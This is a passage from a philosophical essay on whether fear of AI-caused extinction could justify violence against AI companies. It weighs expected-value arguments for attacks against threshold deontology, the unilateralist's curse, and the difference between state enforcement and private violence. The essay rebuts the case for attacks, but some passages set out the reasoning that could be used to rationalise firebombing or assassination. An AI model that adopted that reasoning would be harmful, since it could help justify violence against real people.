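Someone else might set the threshold at 100,000 lives, and the same attack would then meet it. Larry Alexander has objected that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. In practice, someone who already wants to attack has a reason to choose a low one. Counting future generations can also push a slightly helpful attack past the threshold. If extinction would prevent a thousand future lives for every person now alive, an attack would have to lower the probability of extinction by only about 1 in 8 million to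 save a million lives on average.

A threshold deontologist could avoid this by also requiring a high probability that the act will work. Suppose the doctor could kill a healthy stranger for a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a cure for the plague. This would save a million people on average, but many would still refuse to kill him at those odds. Far fewer would refuse if the chance were 90%. Hardly anyone believes that a single attack on an AI company would probably save humanity, so under this requirement the constraint against killing would still hold, however many future people there might be.

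If 8,000 doctors each followed this requirement and turned down an independent 1 in 8,000 chance of saving everyone, together they would turn down a 63% chance of doing so. Taking that chance would have meant up to 8,000 deaths. It seems strange that each refusal could be right when the refusals together are so disastrous. The problem is less serious for attacks on AI companies because the attempts wouldn't be independent. Each attack would add to the backlash and make a treaty harder to win, so thousands of them might make humanity's chances worse.

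Some philosophers hold that the constraint has no threshold. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that certain acts, including the deliberate killing of innocent people, are forbidden whatever the consequences. On her view, nobody may commit murder even to prevent extinction, which rules out assassination completely. Most people find this very hard to accept when the alternative is that everyone dies, including the person the rule protects.

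Absolutism also does less to rule out sabotage. Driving a car carries some risk of killing an innocent person, and an absolute rule against taking any such risk would forbid almost everything. Absolutists therefore have to permit some risks, and a saboteur who doesn't intend to hurt anyone can claim that the risk to bystanders is small enough. To answer, the absolutist has to ask whether the sabotage would achieve anything and weigh that against the danger.

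### "Strategic, not moral"

People who expect extinction usually argue against violence by saying it would fail. The Campbell Ramble essay that started the long Hacker News thread criticizes this restraint as "strategic, not moral". A critic quoted by Mowshowitz in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* similarly tells Yudkowsky that his only logical reason for not using smaller acts of violence is that "they aren't as effective".

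Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives these critics some support. He writes that since violence wouldn't save the world, "we don't need to have a weird upsetting conversation" about whether terrible acts would be worth it. He mentions that people who want to stop AI may be good people with morals, but he chooses not to dwell on this because some readers would find it unconvincing, whereas he can answer everybody by pointing out that violence would be futile.

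Mowshowitz thinks the complaint is unfair. He says nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, so people spend their time on the less obvious claim that it wouldn't work. He finds it absurd to treat someone as a supporter of violence because they didn't volunteer that they would oppose it even if it worked. He compares this to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and getting angry at having had to ask.

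He is right that a person can leave a reason unstated and still hold it, but the context matters. It would be alarming if a man explained, out of the blue, that he doesn't rob banks because they have guards. But if a friend had just told him that robbing a bank would solve his money problems, mentioning the guards would be a natural reply. Yudkowsky is usually answering people who claim that his beliefs make violence sensible, so it isn't sinister that he begins by explaining why violence wouldn't be sensible.

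Still, the Campbell essay is partly right about Yudkowsky, who said in 2008 that his reasons for obeying the prohibition on murder are ultimately about consequences. But calling them "strategic" is misleading. Someone who avoids violence only because it doesn't work would reconsider if it looked as if it might, whereas Yudkowsky means his rule to hold even when a killing looks as if it would help.

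*Are you saying we should panic?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to AI. It says violent outbursts would make things worse, and tells any naive utilitarian who disagrees to give up consequentialist reasoning and follow deontological rules. It also says its authors are not "hardline pacifists" and that some things are worth risking lives for, such as a war a nation has good reason to fight.

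Several readers were unhappy with the argument from futility. The commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who wasn't sure about morality in extreme situations felt "confused and dissatisfied". They reported that other advocates of AI safety had called murder evil for the usual reasons, while conceding that this would do little to persuade people contemplating terrorism. They also saw why a long argument about effectiveness makes people nervous. Ordinary people just say that terrorism is wrong, so someone who produces an elaborate theory instead sounds as though another theory might lead them to a different conclusion.

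Another commenter called the essay a "cop-out" for nearly the opposite reason. They think any act is legitimate if it lowers the probability of extinction, and wanted Yudkowsky to show why violence isn't justified now and when it would be. A commenter on *Terrorism is bad actually* suggested that the moral objection is the only real one, and that people in AI safety refrain from attacking data centres because they don't like violence.

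Mowshowitz thinks an attack would be wrong even if it lowered the risk, and he also thinks it would backfire. He would therefore still reject violence if he were persuaded to give up one of these reasons. Someone who objects only that violence is futile has to examine each new proposal in case it would work, and may be fooled by a clever one.

The two grounds aren't completely independent, however. Evidence that one killing would almost certainly save humanity would refute the claim that violence is futile, and for a threshold deontologist it would also remove the moral objection. Mowshowitz writes that violence is unacceptable with "No exceptions", and if he means it literally, he would have to refuse even then. A threshold deontologist can say that violence would be wrong even if it helped quite a lot, but has to admit that a large enough benefit could make it permissible.

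Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's rule can admit that exceptions are possible and still refuse to act on the belief that they have found one. People can likewise support a ban on drunk driving while accepting that some drunk drivers would get home safely, if they think a driver who has been drinking is a bad judge of whether he is one of them.

### If politics fails

The Dossier claims that no prominent figure in the movement has said what to do if democracy proves too slow. Yudkowsky had addressed something close to this in a 2022 post about how to behave when the odds of survival are very poor. When a reader raised an unethical plan, he replied that everyone would almost certainly die even if it worked. He said people who abandon their ethics imagine that they must be getting something in return, but that they only reduce whatever chance of survival is left.

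A commenter on his 2026 essay asked the same question that The Dossier raises: "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" Another replied that on Yudkowsky's view the answer is extinction, hopefully with some dignity. People who hold this view would keep trying lawful methods, and if none worked, everyone would die.

Moral constraints commonly forbid killing even when more people will die as a result. A surgeon whose five patients will die without transplants may not kill a healthy man for his organs, even after she has tried every legitimate source. Likewise, someone who regards the rule against killing as absolute believes it still holds when politics has failed and everyone's life is at stake, incredible as that may seem.

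A rule consequentialist would ask what would happen if everyone felt free to use violence once politics had failed. Any movement that lost an important vote could claim that politics had failed. Political failure is also rarely permanent, since a legislature can pass next year what it rejected this year. Yudkowsky also argues in his essays that despair is a bad state for making decisions. He warns people not to wait until they are strongly tempted before asking whether they have become wiser than their ethics.

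The Dossier's question is hardest for a threshold deontologist. While a treaty is still possible, the main reason to expect an attack to do more harm than good is that it might ruin the chance of one. If a treaty became impossible, that risk would disappear, and a smaller benefit might justify an attack. But AI companies would be no harder to replace, and if Yudkowsky is right that others would carry on the work, an attack could only delay it.

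Many philosophers reject the kind of addition that makes even a short delay look hugely valuable because 8 billion people each get one more day of life. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, getting painful electric shocks while millions of people watch a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the station must do it however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what he suffers. Similarly, someone might hold that one extra day for each person can't justify killing 10 people, however many get the day.

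This reply is weaker against a delay of a month or two, which a dying person might value a great deal. But few people think it would be permissible for a hospital to kill a healthy visitor to give every patient another month.

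## Should anyone act alone on their own estimate?

Premise 5 of the inference is that the person deciding is in a position to know that the other premises are true. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still doubt that any individual knows enough to act on it. How much this doubt matters depends on whether the person is unsure that AI is dangerous or unsure that an attack would reduce the danger.

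### Doubt about the danger

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and that people should stop arguing themselves into fear and go ahead with it. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, whose author put the risk of extinction at 33%, replies with the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what the starship was going to do, and the post argues that this uncertainty should not reassure anyone.

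Past experience doesn't settle how high the risk is either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests that the risk from AI is close to zero. But according to the post, a more intelligent species has also succeeded an earlier kind of human about a dozen times, and the older species died out every time, which suggests a risk close to 100%.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the optimists are right and AI poses no risk, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 50%. Their estimate should then be 5%, or 400 million expected deaths. The optimists' view lowers the estimate but can't bring it to zero, because a probability can't be negative. Doubt about the danger therefore does little to block the inference from expected deaths to support for violence.

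### Doubt about the act

Unlike a danger, an attack could either prevent deaths or cause them. In the earlier example, an attack with a 40% chance of helping and a 60% chance of doing equal harm would cause 1.6 million deaths on average. If the two chances are swapped, it would save 1.6 million lives on average. Nobody has good enough evidence to tell whether the chance of helping is 40% or 60%.

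People have been wrong before about whether their actions would help or harm their cause. One participant in the 2023 discussion cited environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and, in the participant's view, made climate change worse. The anonymous poster replied to doubts like these that nobody has perfect knowledge, so people have to go by expected value. That is true, but if an attack is as likely to do harm as good, and the possible gains and losses are equally large, they cancel out and leave only the harm to the people the attack would hurt.

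The same doubt might seem to rule out peaceful campaigning. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that attempts to improve the long-term future are prone to backfiring because their effects are inherently difficult to predict. In the forum discussion *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, one participant guesses that most of the first people to raise the alarm about AI thought they might be doing harm.

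But a campaigner who turns out to be wrong usually hasn't killed anyone, and can change course. Someone who can't tell which projects would help can also wait. *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a forum post about a philosopher's work on this problem, suggests saving resources until better evidence appears. Waiting is risky if time is short, but people who wait can still change their minds.

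### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people can cause trouble when many of them are able to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with a hypothetical in which 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country in effect decides for everyone.

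In their model, N people each estimate the value of some act. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and everyone acts if their own estimate is above zero. Suppose the act is really harmful, and each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a beneficial one. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them acts. With 100 people, the chance is over 99%. For the group of 20, the chance would fall to 5% only if each person were wrong about one time in 390.

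In the model, nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism. People underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it, but one overestimate is enough for the act to happen, however many others underestimate it. Yudkowsky's 2008 essays warned that human minds are biased towards seizing power. The curse would still apply to someone who dismissed that warning because they were sure of their own selflessness.

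The errors of people who read the same blogs are not really independent. If all 20 always thought alike, the chance that anyone acted would fall to 5%, but whenever one of them wanted to act, all 20 would.

Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to projects that any one person can spoil. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays dead. A campaign for a treaty is similar if one attack can discredit it.

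People who fear delays to AI can also claim a right to act on their own estimates. According to *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against its opponents, arguing that AI can cure diseases and anyone who delays it is a murderer. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Someone who expected AI to prevent half of those deaths would blame a month's delay for 2.5 million deaths. By naive expected-value reasoning, this person could have as good a case for attacking PauseAI as a pessimist has for attacking OpenAI.

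### Allowing for one's own optimism

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. The obvious first step is to share information and talk before deciding. This hardly works for violence, because people planning a crime can't ask their critics to check the plan, so they hear mainly from those who already agree with them.

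Another remedy comes from auctions. The winner tends to be whoever most overrates the item, so a sensible bidder offers less than it seems to be worth. Someone about to act alone should likewise assume that they are the most optimistic of the people who could act, and ask whether the act still looks worthwhile. In one version of the model, if two people could act, each should do so only if the benefit looks at least about half as large as a typical error in estimating it. With four people, the benefit has to look at least as large as a typical error.

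The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* extends this reasoning. My decision matters only if nobody else is going to act. In that case, the others have presumably all judged the act harmful, and they are as sensible as I am, so I should hold back. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone holds back regardless of what they believe, and I can no longer infer anything from their inaction.

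The post's solution is for people to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. By its calculation, if 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time, each should act on about 15% of favourable impressions. The chance that at least one of them commits a harmful act is then about 43%, compared with almost 99% if they all trust their first impressions. If they vote and obey the result, the chance is less than 2%.

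Many people have believed for years that AI will probably kill everyone, and almost none of them have turned to violence. Someone considering an attack on an AI company could take this as evidence that they may have missed a problem others noticed. The evidence is weaker than it would be in the model, where people hold back only because they think the act would do harm. Real people may hold back because they think killing is wrong or because they fear prison, and neither reason shows that an attack would fail.

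The remaining remedy leaves people free to believe what they like and limits only what they do. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest following existing laws and customs wherever the curse would disappear if everyone did so. Laws against arson and murder fit that description well. Where there are no such laws, people could hold a majority vote, or at least imagine how one would go.

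An imagined vote is easy to get wrong. Mowshowitz describes Instagram comments that cheered the attack on Altman's home, and says polls show large parts of the public no longer firmly oppose political violence. Someone who read enough of those comments might expect to win the vote. Bostrom and colleagues think imagining a vote would still help somewhat, provided the most enthusiastic people realise they are unusual.

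### When informed people disagree

If people should defer to others about what to do, perhaps they should also defer about how dangerous AI is. Informed people disagree about that. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and its title sums up Kraus's objection. Hinton, as mentioned earlier, lowered his estimate after considering what others think. If Yudkowsky averaged his 95% with LeCun's 0.01%, he would get about 48%, which most people would still find terrifying.

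Someone who defers to others about violence gets a clearer answer, because hardly anyone who believes in the danger says that an attack would reduce it. Mowshowitz quotes Soares as saying that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". The believers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since few people would publicly admit to favouring violence. But critics who say that believers ought to be violent mostly assume that violence would work, and offer little evidence that it would.

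Yudkowsky is willing to disagree with most AI researchers about extinction, so a critic might ask why he should listen to anybody about violence. One answer is that other people can examine an unpopular estimate and argue with it before anyone gets hurt. A commenter on another forum post summarizes this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

People who acted on their own estimate of a coming disaster have a discouraging record. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, carried out bombings for nearly 20 years. According to Tech Policy Press, he justified them as necessary to destroy modern technology before it led to disaster for humanity. The bombs killed three people and did not stop technology from advancing.

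The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a more sympathetic example. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Although Rotblat was an expert trying to prevent a catastrophe, he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project.

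Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) extends the earlier argument about mistaken exceptions to cover assassination, and suggests that even people who really can foresee the results should refuse to act. It acknowledges that people who want to break a rule will look for signs that others have already broken it. Someone might cite the attacks on Altman's home, for instance, but those attacks don't show that the rule against violence has collapsed, and treating them as permission would lead to more violence.

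### Fences

One reply to the anonymous poster in 2023 relied on "Chesterton-Schelling fences". Chesterton's fence is the principle that nobody should remove a fence without knowing why it is there. A Schelling fence is a line that people agree not to cross, to avoid sliding further than they intended. A Chesterton-Schelling fence combines the two and is a moral rule that people should respect even if they think they know what it is for.

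Someone who thinks the rule against violence exists only to save lives may drop it when violence seems likely to save more. But the rule also lets opponents negotiate without fearing each other, and a person who hadn't thought of that might notice only after the negotiations had ended. Similarly, a man who learned that killing is wrong because God forbids it may think the rule has lost its purpose when he loses his faith, although it also lets people live together safely.

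The poster asked whether preventing extinction was a legitimate exception. The reply accepted that there are a few narrow exceptions but said finding them takes a lot of careful analysis.

Readers of the original argument about fences objected that it could block any moral progress. In the 1950s, a man who didn't believe in God might have seen no good reason to condemn homosexuality, but the argument seems to imply that he should respect the prohibition anyway. Its defender had chosen the word "respect" rather than "obey" to leave room for such cases, but didn't explain how to recognise them. However, people could challenge that prohibition without injuring anyone and see how society fared as it weakened, which isn't possible with a killing.

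### Whistleblowers, rescuers and rebels

Deferring to the majority would also have stopped some people almost everyone now admires. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. It argues that in most areas people need more encouragement to act alone, because fear and loyalty already hold them back.

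Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better. They suggest that people may remember the times when acting alone succeeded more readily than the times when it failed. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public rather than only officials with security clearances. A would-be attacker could not easily claim that they would win a vote among everyone the attack would affect.

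Most of these cases also differ from an attack on an AI company in reversibility, openness and harm to others. Ellsberg could not take the documents back, but the public could read them and judge whether he had been right. Petrov refused to start an irreversible process. Schindler and Tubman worked in secret, but they were helping people who wanted to escape, and they didn't have to kill anyone to do it. Someone who firebombs a building gives nobody a chance to object beforehand, endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and can't bring back anyone who dies.

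Rebels are harder to distinguish from a lone attacker, because they do kill people. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that the English Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament was defending norms the king had violated. Parliament at least decided as a body and raised its army openly, so its war is a poor precedent for one person with a firebomb.

But most people would probably approve of someone bombing Hitler's car in 1942, even though the act would have been secret, deadly and impossible to undo. Hitler was already directing mass murder, so nobody needed a disputed forecast to know that he was dangerous. The example shows that acting alone can be right even when an act has all three features, but those features are reasons to demand much better evidence. A person who attacks an AI company over a future catastrophe has much worse evidence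 than Hitler's would-be assassin.

### Developers who act alone

The curse applies to AI developers as well. If a dozen companies could each build a superintelligence, the one that most underrates the danger may be the first to try. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often keep the problem under control. A chemist can propose a doubtful malaria drug because it will be tested for years before patients receive it. He thinks the problem is most worrying where society lacks such safeguards, and gives future AI as an example.

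An attacker could therefore claim to be stopping somebody else's reckless decision. If the danger is real, the companies may be acting recklessly, but the attacker would be making a decision for everyone too. Scientists have sometimes avoided both problems by deciding together. In 1974, American microbiologists worried about the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, agreed to stop the research until they could discuss it. The pause held until the following February, when they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on guidelines for continuing.

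## Can someone support force by states and reject violence by individuals?

Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI companies to pause their research voluntarily, as biologists did before the Asilomar conference, so in TIME in March 2023 he asked governments to make them stop. He wanted a worldwide ban, enforced by tracking every sale of GPUs (the specialised chips that train AI) and by armed force. If a country outside the agreement started building a GPU cluster, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

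He also condemns private individuals who attack AI companies. Some critics see a double standard, and ask why an air force may destroy a data centre to save humanity but an individual with a bomb may not.

### What Yudkowsky wrote, and what people quote

People most often misquote Yudkowsky as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase that doesn't appear in the essay. The phrase leaves out the worldwide ban, so a reader might picture someone blowing up an ordinary data centre now. Futurism quoted his sentence accurately, but the web address of its article contains the words "bomb datacenters".

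People also falsely quote him as proposing to "nuke" data centres. He did write that preventing extinction by AI should be "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of one. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is therefore blunt but based on what he wrote. Some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied that he meant the risk of retaliation, and that states should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to respond with nuclear ones.

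However, he had once said something closer to the false quotation. On a podcast before the TIME essay, he wondered aloud how the United States and China could come to sign a treaty committing both to use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. When someone later brought up the remark, he said he had forgotten making it and had been trying to picture a world that had survived, not recommending a policy. He recanted and apologised for the phrasing and the example. He didn't propose nuclear enforcement in TIME and doesn't support it now.

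Yudkowsky's defenders make a different mistake when they describe the airstrike as a penalty for breaking a treaty. He was writing about countries that had not signed the treaty and so could not break it. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he again wanted states to risk a shooting conflict to destroy "an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country". He called this his "best bad take" and said he had no realistic plan.

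### Force that people can see coming

In April 2026, Yudkowsky argued that lawful force differs from violence by individuals because people can predict and avoid it. In a well-run state, force comes from only a few sources, and people can learn the rules and stay out of trouble. They know that if they pay their taxes, nobody will come to arrest them. He acknowledges that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, and that the rules can be unfair. A peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of his harvest suffers an injustice, but he at least knows how to avoid the soldiers.

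People can't reliably avoid private violence by following rules. Suppose a company stops training large models because one group threatened to attack it. A rival group that wants AI sooner then threatens to attack any company that stops. Even if both groups publish clear rules, the company can't obey both. And if anyone may enforce their own rules, nobody can find out how many rules there are. Yudkowsky's distinction between state force and individual violence therefore depends on having few sources of force, as well as rules that people can learn.

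Advance warning can also save lives. In his debate with Shapira, Alioto pointed out that people work in data centres, and an airstrike could kill them. But if a government warns that it will destroy a data centre unless the owner shuts it down, the owner has a chance to comply and the staff have a chance to leave. Someone planning an arson attack can't easily give that warning without getting caught.

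Predictability alone doesn't make force legitimate, though. A gangster who collects protection money every Friday is predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid broken windows by paying him, but he still has no right to the money. Citizens can at least challenge a law in court or vote against the people who passed it. Yudkowsky's distinction explains why most people would be less frightened by a new law than by a new gang, but someone who wants the law still has to show that it's good.

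In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that lawful force isn't always right and unlawful force isn't always wrong, and he allowed that someone could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. He also said that shooting a city councillor would harm society, even over housing rules that Yudkowsky himself thinks are wrong.

### A rule that binds every company

Yudkowsky also wants a law for a practical reason. A ban works only if it covers every country, and no private attacker could impose such a ban, because other companies would continue the work.

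A law can also remove the reason to race. Suppose the heads of two companies would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but each would rather build it than let the other build it first. An attack on one company gives its rival a chance to pull ahead and gives neither a reason to slow down. But if a government bans both from continuing, backs the ban with the threat of force, and can check that they have stopped, they can reach the outcome they both prefer without having to trust each other.

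Shapira says Yudkowsky mentioned airstrikes because he feared that politicians would sign a treaty with penalties too small to deter violations. In Shapira's example, a government that expected superintelligence to be worth a trillion dollars a year would willingly accept sanctions that cost the country a billion dollars a year. Destroying the data centre would instead take away what the government hoped to gain. This argument supports strong enforcement but doesn't show that enforcement has to be military. Cutting off a country's chip supply early enough might achieve the same thing.

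### Did the essay call for violence?

Shapira told Alioto that the proposal was the treaty, and that the airstrike was a detail about what would happen if all else failed. He compared the policy to a tree of possibilities where, on most branches, the major powers sign, nobody dares to build a forbidden data centre, and nobody gets hurt. He thinks it is misleading to describe the whole policy by its worst outcome.

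Alioto considered Yudkowsky's words violent because they described violence. He said that lawfulness and justification were separate questions, and that he would also call a policy of shooting saboteurs at a dam violent, though he considers it justified. Shapira replied that, by this definition, anyone who proposes a law with serious enforcement is calling for violence. He thought the definition strange but was willing to accept it for the sake of argument.

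He then asked what Alioto would have said if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement" instead of mentioning an airstrike. Alioto said he would have agreed and wouldn't have considered it a call for violence, even though he would have understood the phrase to include military action. He thought the milder wording was less likely to alarm or mislead people.

This is a weak point in Alioto's case. If both wordings allow the same airstrike, a country that defies the ban is in equal danger under either. Yudkowsky has a principled reason for preferring the harsher one. He says he learned from George Orwell that governments use vague language to win support for brutal policies without having to justify the cost. A voter who supports "sufficient enforcement" without realising it might include an airstrike hasn't really agreed to one.

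Alioto had a stronger argument about countries that don't sign. He imagined France declining to join and then building a data centre in Paris that might only stream video games. He read the TIME passage as allowing other countries to bomb it. Shapira conceded part of this. He said that if only the United States and China agreed on a ban and then attacked data centres in countries that had refused to join, the ban wouldn't be much of an international treaty, and people could reasonably call the attack excessively violent.

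Alioto was wrong to say that Yudkowsky wanted one country to act alone on its own intelligence reports. Yudkowsky had called for multinational agreements and written about allied countries, though he left open who would decide on a strike.

By the end, both men agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't called for lawless violence and wasn't to blame for the attack on Altman's home. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about the word "violence", and settling it wouldn't show whether the policy was a good idea.

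### Every law rests on force

A more basic objection is that force by states can kill people just as violence by individuals can. One participant in the 2023 argument about the TIME essay couldn't understand people who stop recognising violence when someone in authority commits it. The participant wrote that a police officer who shoots a man may have acted legally and even rightly, but has still been violent.

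Yudkowsky largely agrees with this objection. He thinks threatening force and never needing to use it is morally not very different from using it, and he admits that effective treaties can lead to sanctions that starve families. The objection therefore works against people who claim a ban would be peaceful, but not against people who admit the harm and think the ban is justified anyway.

The objection also doesn't show that state force and private violence are equivalent. Nearly everyone accepts that police may arrest a suspected murderer, while few people think his neighbours may lock him in a cellar. Both are uses of force, possibly against a guilty man, but the police have to answer to a court, and the neighbours might have the wrong man. A pacifist can consistently reject both, but someone who accepts only the arrest already makes much the same distinction as Yudkowsky.

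### States that break their own rules

Real governments often fall short of the well-run state that Yudkowsky describes. A commenter on his 2026 essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but doubted that states always punish predictably and that private groups always act as vigilantes. Many governments make exceptions to their own laws whenever it suits them, so their citizens can't predict what they will do. The commenter thought that even Parliament's war against Charles I owed its legitimacy to the norms it defended, not to Parliament's place in the state.

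If the test is whether force upholds established norms, holding public office is at most a sign of passing it. But the test doesn't help someone who attacks an AI company. Parliament could point to customs that the king was supposed to follow. No country has adopted a rule against building superintelligence, so the attacker would be enforcing a personal rule. The attacker could appeal to the general rule against endangering other people's lives, but people disagree about whether AI companies are breaking it.

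The same test could count against states. If a coalition used force to shut down foreign data centres while its own members quietly trained large models, it would be breaking the norm it claimed to defend. Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME avoids that hypocrisy, at least as written, because it allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. In 2023 someone asked supporters of the ban whether they would approve of bombing an American data centre if China and Russia had joined the agreement and the United States had not. One said yes, and compared it to stopping an American programme to build a bioweapon that nobody could survive. A supporter who said no would find it hard to claim that they cared about the rule and not just their own side.

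### Countries that never signed

People who call the proposal ordinary treaty enforcement have to explain why a treaty should bind countries that rejected it. In a discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one commenter knew of no treaty that permits force against a country outside it that hasn't attacked a member first. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The commenter thought Israel was right to strike but had acted unlawfully and without any treaty's authority.

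Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their members and that his proposal was extraordinary. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a newer treaty proposal, the speaker also warns against treating such a treaty as perfectly normal, but cites limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on ozone-damaging chemicals to show that countries have done similar things to some extent.

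A strike on a country that hadn't signed the treaty would still differ from a private attack because the coalition could announce the rule years in advance and give the country every chance to comply. But the country would have had no part in making the rule. One critic imagined Uganda building an AI to search for a cure for a disease that is killing its people, and being bombed under a treaty it never agreed to. Yudkowsky would reply that a superintelligence built in Uganda would kill people everywhere, so the project isn't only Uganda's business. That is a serious answer if he is right about the danger, but if he is wrong, the coalition would have needlessly bombed a medical research project.

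Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, objects that enforcement would require a global police state, in which officials would have to look inside every data centre and chips would have to report how their owners used them. Because people could also train AI on ordinary processors, Haldar expects governments to end up monitoring all computing, along with chip factories and large uses of electricity. Yudkowsky replies that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading to every country, and they were wrong. He wants to collect the most expensive AI chips in a limited number of supervised data centres, which most people would never notice.

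That argument is convincing as long as dangerous AI requires enormous numbers of expensive chips. But Yudkowsky also wanted the legal limit on computing power to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less. If it fell far enough, inspectors would have to monitor computers much closer to ordinary ones, and Haldar's prediction would start to look realistic.

### Risking a nuclear war

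The worst case is a strike on a country with nuclear weapons. Haldar objects that Yudkowsky would actually doom humanity to prevent a purely theoretical catastrophe. The size of a person's extinction estimate matters more in judging such a strike than in judging a firebombing.

Suppose a strike on a rogue data centre has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 4 billion people, which is an average of 800 million deaths. To save as many lives as it would take on average, the strike would have to lower the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% could hardly believe that bombing one building would do that. Someone who puts it at 90% might, but only if they thought this particular data centre was likely to produce a superintelligence.

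Supporters hope that the threat will make the strike unnecessary. If there is a 95% chance that the country gives in, the chance of nuclear war falls to 1% and the expected deaths to 40 million. The threat would then have to lower the probability of extinction by only half a percentage point. Governments with low estimates of the risk would therefore have a good reason to make the threat but no good reason to carry it out if it failed, and a country that understood this might ignore them. Yudkowsky seems to recognise this problem, as he says the great powers would need to convince everyone that they fear superintelligence more than using military force.

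A critic of the TIME essay doubted that any nuclear power would give in. He imagined China ordering the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance that America would obey at less than 1%. Americans would suspect a bluff and worry that giving in would invite more demands. They might also speed up their AI research and hide their data centres. The example is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky imagines a broad alliance that has already closed its own projects, not a single rival. But national pride and fear of further demands would remain.

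The critic also argued that a world willing to risk nuclear war over AI would be willing to try many other things first, such as imposing sanctions or spending vast sums on safety research. Yudkowsky can accept much of this, because he treats an airstrike as a step to take after diplomacy has failed. Someone could also support a ban enforced by sanctions and inspections but reject any strike on a nuclear power. They would have to accept that a determined nuclear power might ignore the ban.

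### Will people hear the difference?

Even if the distinction is sound, headlines might leave it out. Alioto thinks talk of airstrikes harms Yudkowsky's cause because people can misunderstand it, and some readers in 2023 worried that the public would hear only "bomb data centres". Whether the essay incited anyone is a separate question from whether its argument was consistent.

Yudkowsky replies that vague threats are dangerous too, because wars start when one side doesn't realise what the other will fight over. He cites a theory that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite language of Britain's warnings for weakness. A commenter corrected the history, writing that Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had convinced him that the British were bluffing. In that version, plainer wording might not have helped.

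Alioto suggested that Yudkowsky should have discussed airstrikes only in private meetings with presidents. That would have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but it would also have meant asking the public to support a policy without telling them that it might lead to war.

### From an airstrike to a firebomb

Supporting enforcement by states doesn't commit anyone to supporting private violence. A critic who infers one from the other needs an extra principle, perhaps that individuals may use force whenever a state would be justified in using it but doesn't. Few people believe this about other laws. Someone can support prison sentences for tax evasion without believing that individuals may kidnap tax evaders whom the government fails to prosecute.

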